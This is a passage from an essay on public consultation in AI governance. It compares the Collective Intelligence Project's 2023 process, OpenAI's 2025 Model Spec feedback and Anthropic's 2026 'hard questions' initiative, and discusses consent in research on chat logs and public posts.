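The first and fourth recommendations call for the kind of evidence that logs provide. Participants had directly supported monitoring, since two statements about checking for harm after release ranked 22nd and 33rd. The recommendation to share usage data came more from the organisers, who argued that researchers can't reduce harms effectively without knowing what people use AI for.

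Although participants ranked regulation second, none of the six recommendations calls for a new law. The organisers meant them to complement government efforts already under way. But companies can carry out most of the recommendations voluntarily, and doing so would not give participants the regulation they asked for. Birhane and colleagues warn that consultations run by private organisations can't replace democratic politics.

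### OpenAI's reply and what came later

In its reply, which the Collective Intelligence Project published with the results, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough testing. It also listed existing work, including grants for ten teams studying public input, and promised research and partnerships in line with the recommendations. OpenAI gave no deadlines in the reply and did not say whether it would show that it enforced its usage rules.

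OpenAI has since done several things that resemble the recommendations. It studied emotional dependence on ChatGPT with the MIT Media Lab, published research on how people use the chatbot, and now regularly releases usage totals. None of this proves that the 1,000 participants influenced the company. OpenAI had already named overreliance as a risk when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, three months before the vote, and usage figures can also be good publicity.

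OpenAI's later consultations are easier to trace because they concern a specific document, the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says that outside feedback contributed to the February update and mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers or a model drafted changes to the document. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

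The 2025 record is much better evidence of influence than the 2023 reply, because OpenAI linked specific changes to what participants had said. But OpenAI chose the prompts and didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. The 80% isn't a pure measure of support for the Model Spec, because the model that applied the spec had also been trained on data about human preferences.

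### Anthropic's "hard questions"

In July 2026, Anthropic invited the public to send in their hardest questions about AI. The company's announcement, *Inviting hard questions* (2026), says the initiative builds on its poll of Americans, interviews with Claude users, dozens of focus groups and analysis of conversations. Anthropic promises to publicly track the specific actions it takes on the questions and to be clear about where it might fall short. This goes further than OpenAI's 2023 promise to consider and respond. However, the announcement doesn't name a decision that the questions could change, and Anthropic still decides how to act on them.

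The initiative is also an advertising campaign. According to The Stable's *Mother Anthropic invites the world to ask hard questions about AI*, the agency Mother created it as an extension of the company's "Keep Thinking" brand platform. The promise may still be sincere, but such a campaign can succeed by making people feel heard, even if nothing changes.

Published evidence of progress needs to show which question led to which action. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) groups its assessment under five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety. Its foreword quotes people from the interviews, including a worker in Colombia who had more time to cook with their mother thanks to AI. These quotes show that the company heard people, but they don't show that those people influenced it. Anthropic also says that its research on how AI affects people leads to changes in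 Claude's behaviour. To check that claim or the July promise, the public would need a list of each question or finding, the decision it affected, and what changed.

### How to tell whether input changed a decision

A company could publish its plans before it consults anyone, so that people can see what the consultation changed. Suppose it intends to withdraw a chatbot companion with two weeks' notice, and participants ask for six months' notice and a copy of their conversations. The company then gives three months' notice, refuses the copies, and explains why. Because a company could publish a deliberately harsh plan in order to appear to give way, an independent auditor should also check its internal plans from before the consultation.

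The three company exercises meet different parts of this standard.

| | Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What input could change | Which risks to test for | The Model Spec | Not specified |
| Who set the agenda | Organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements | OpenAI chose the prompts | The public sends in questions |
| What the company reports | A general reply from OpenAI | Changes adopted, deferred or rejected | Actions and shortfalls, as promised |
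| Could participants check the result? | Six could comment on the recommendations | No | Not specified |

In one of the clearest cases of users changing a company's decision, OpenAI temporarily brought back GPT-4o after users protested against its withdrawal. OpenAI had not consulted them. Davies and colleagues argue that such pressure from below is also a form of participation. It can work quickly, but it favours people who are well organised or loud.

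Participation would be stronger if its result were binding. Davies and colleagues describe a scale that runs from public processes that only inform a decision to ones that make it, and they place the early experiments by AI companies at the lower end. As an example of an institution with more power, they cite the permanent citizens' assembly in Paris, which can propose legislation to the city council and could address the use of AI in public services.

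Researchers are also testing whether AI can make participation cheaper. In one version of the experiment in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), an AI agent interviews a person and then represents them in a discussion with other agents. The researchers ask participants whether they had influence over the outcome. A person could feel influential because the interview went well, so it would also be worth checking whether the policy changes when their views do. The person also can't change their mind during the discussion, because they aren't part of it.

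### Studying people who were never asked

People whose posts and chats are studied usually have less say than participants in even a weak consultation. Birhane and colleagues write that participation "requires knowing that one is participating". A person who asked Claude where a candidate stood on an issue may not know that Anthropic could count the conversation in its study of political use before the US midterm elections. If the model misread the question, the person would have no chance to correct it.

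Researchers can defend this on several grounds. Anyone can read posts on an open forum, and researchers can paraphrase them so that a search engine won't lead back to the writer. Researchers who study logs can remove personal details and publish only totals. The results can also serve the public. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by outside groups, which are a step towards the data sharing that the Collective Intelligence Project recommended.

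These precautions protect people's privacy but don't give them a say. They can make mistakes harder to correct, because once a researcher has removed every identifying detail, nobody can find the person who could point out an error. People who post in a support group for chatbot relationships may be writing for others like themselves, not for researchers. A study that describes the group as dependent can also embarrass its members without naming any of them.

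Sloane and colleagues recommend asking users for consent before using their data to improve AI systems, letting them opt out, and compensating those who take part. Research on posts and logs could follow the same principle, as studies of donated chat histories already do, but asking for consent affects the results. Suppose 5% of users have suffered a certain harm, and 30% of them agree to share their chats, compared with 60% of other users. The harm would appear in only about 2.6% of the donated histories. Researchers who want to know how common a harm is therefore have a reason to include people who wouldn't volunteer.

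Studies of usage data and public posts could still give people more control than they do now. Companies could tell users about this kind of research and let them opt out of it separately from training. A panel of users could review the planned questions and categories, and veto any that seemed too intrusive. For public posts, researchers could ask 200 of the writers whether the model had labelled their posts correctly. The writers know best what they meant, so their answers would test the labels and give them a chance to correct mistakes.
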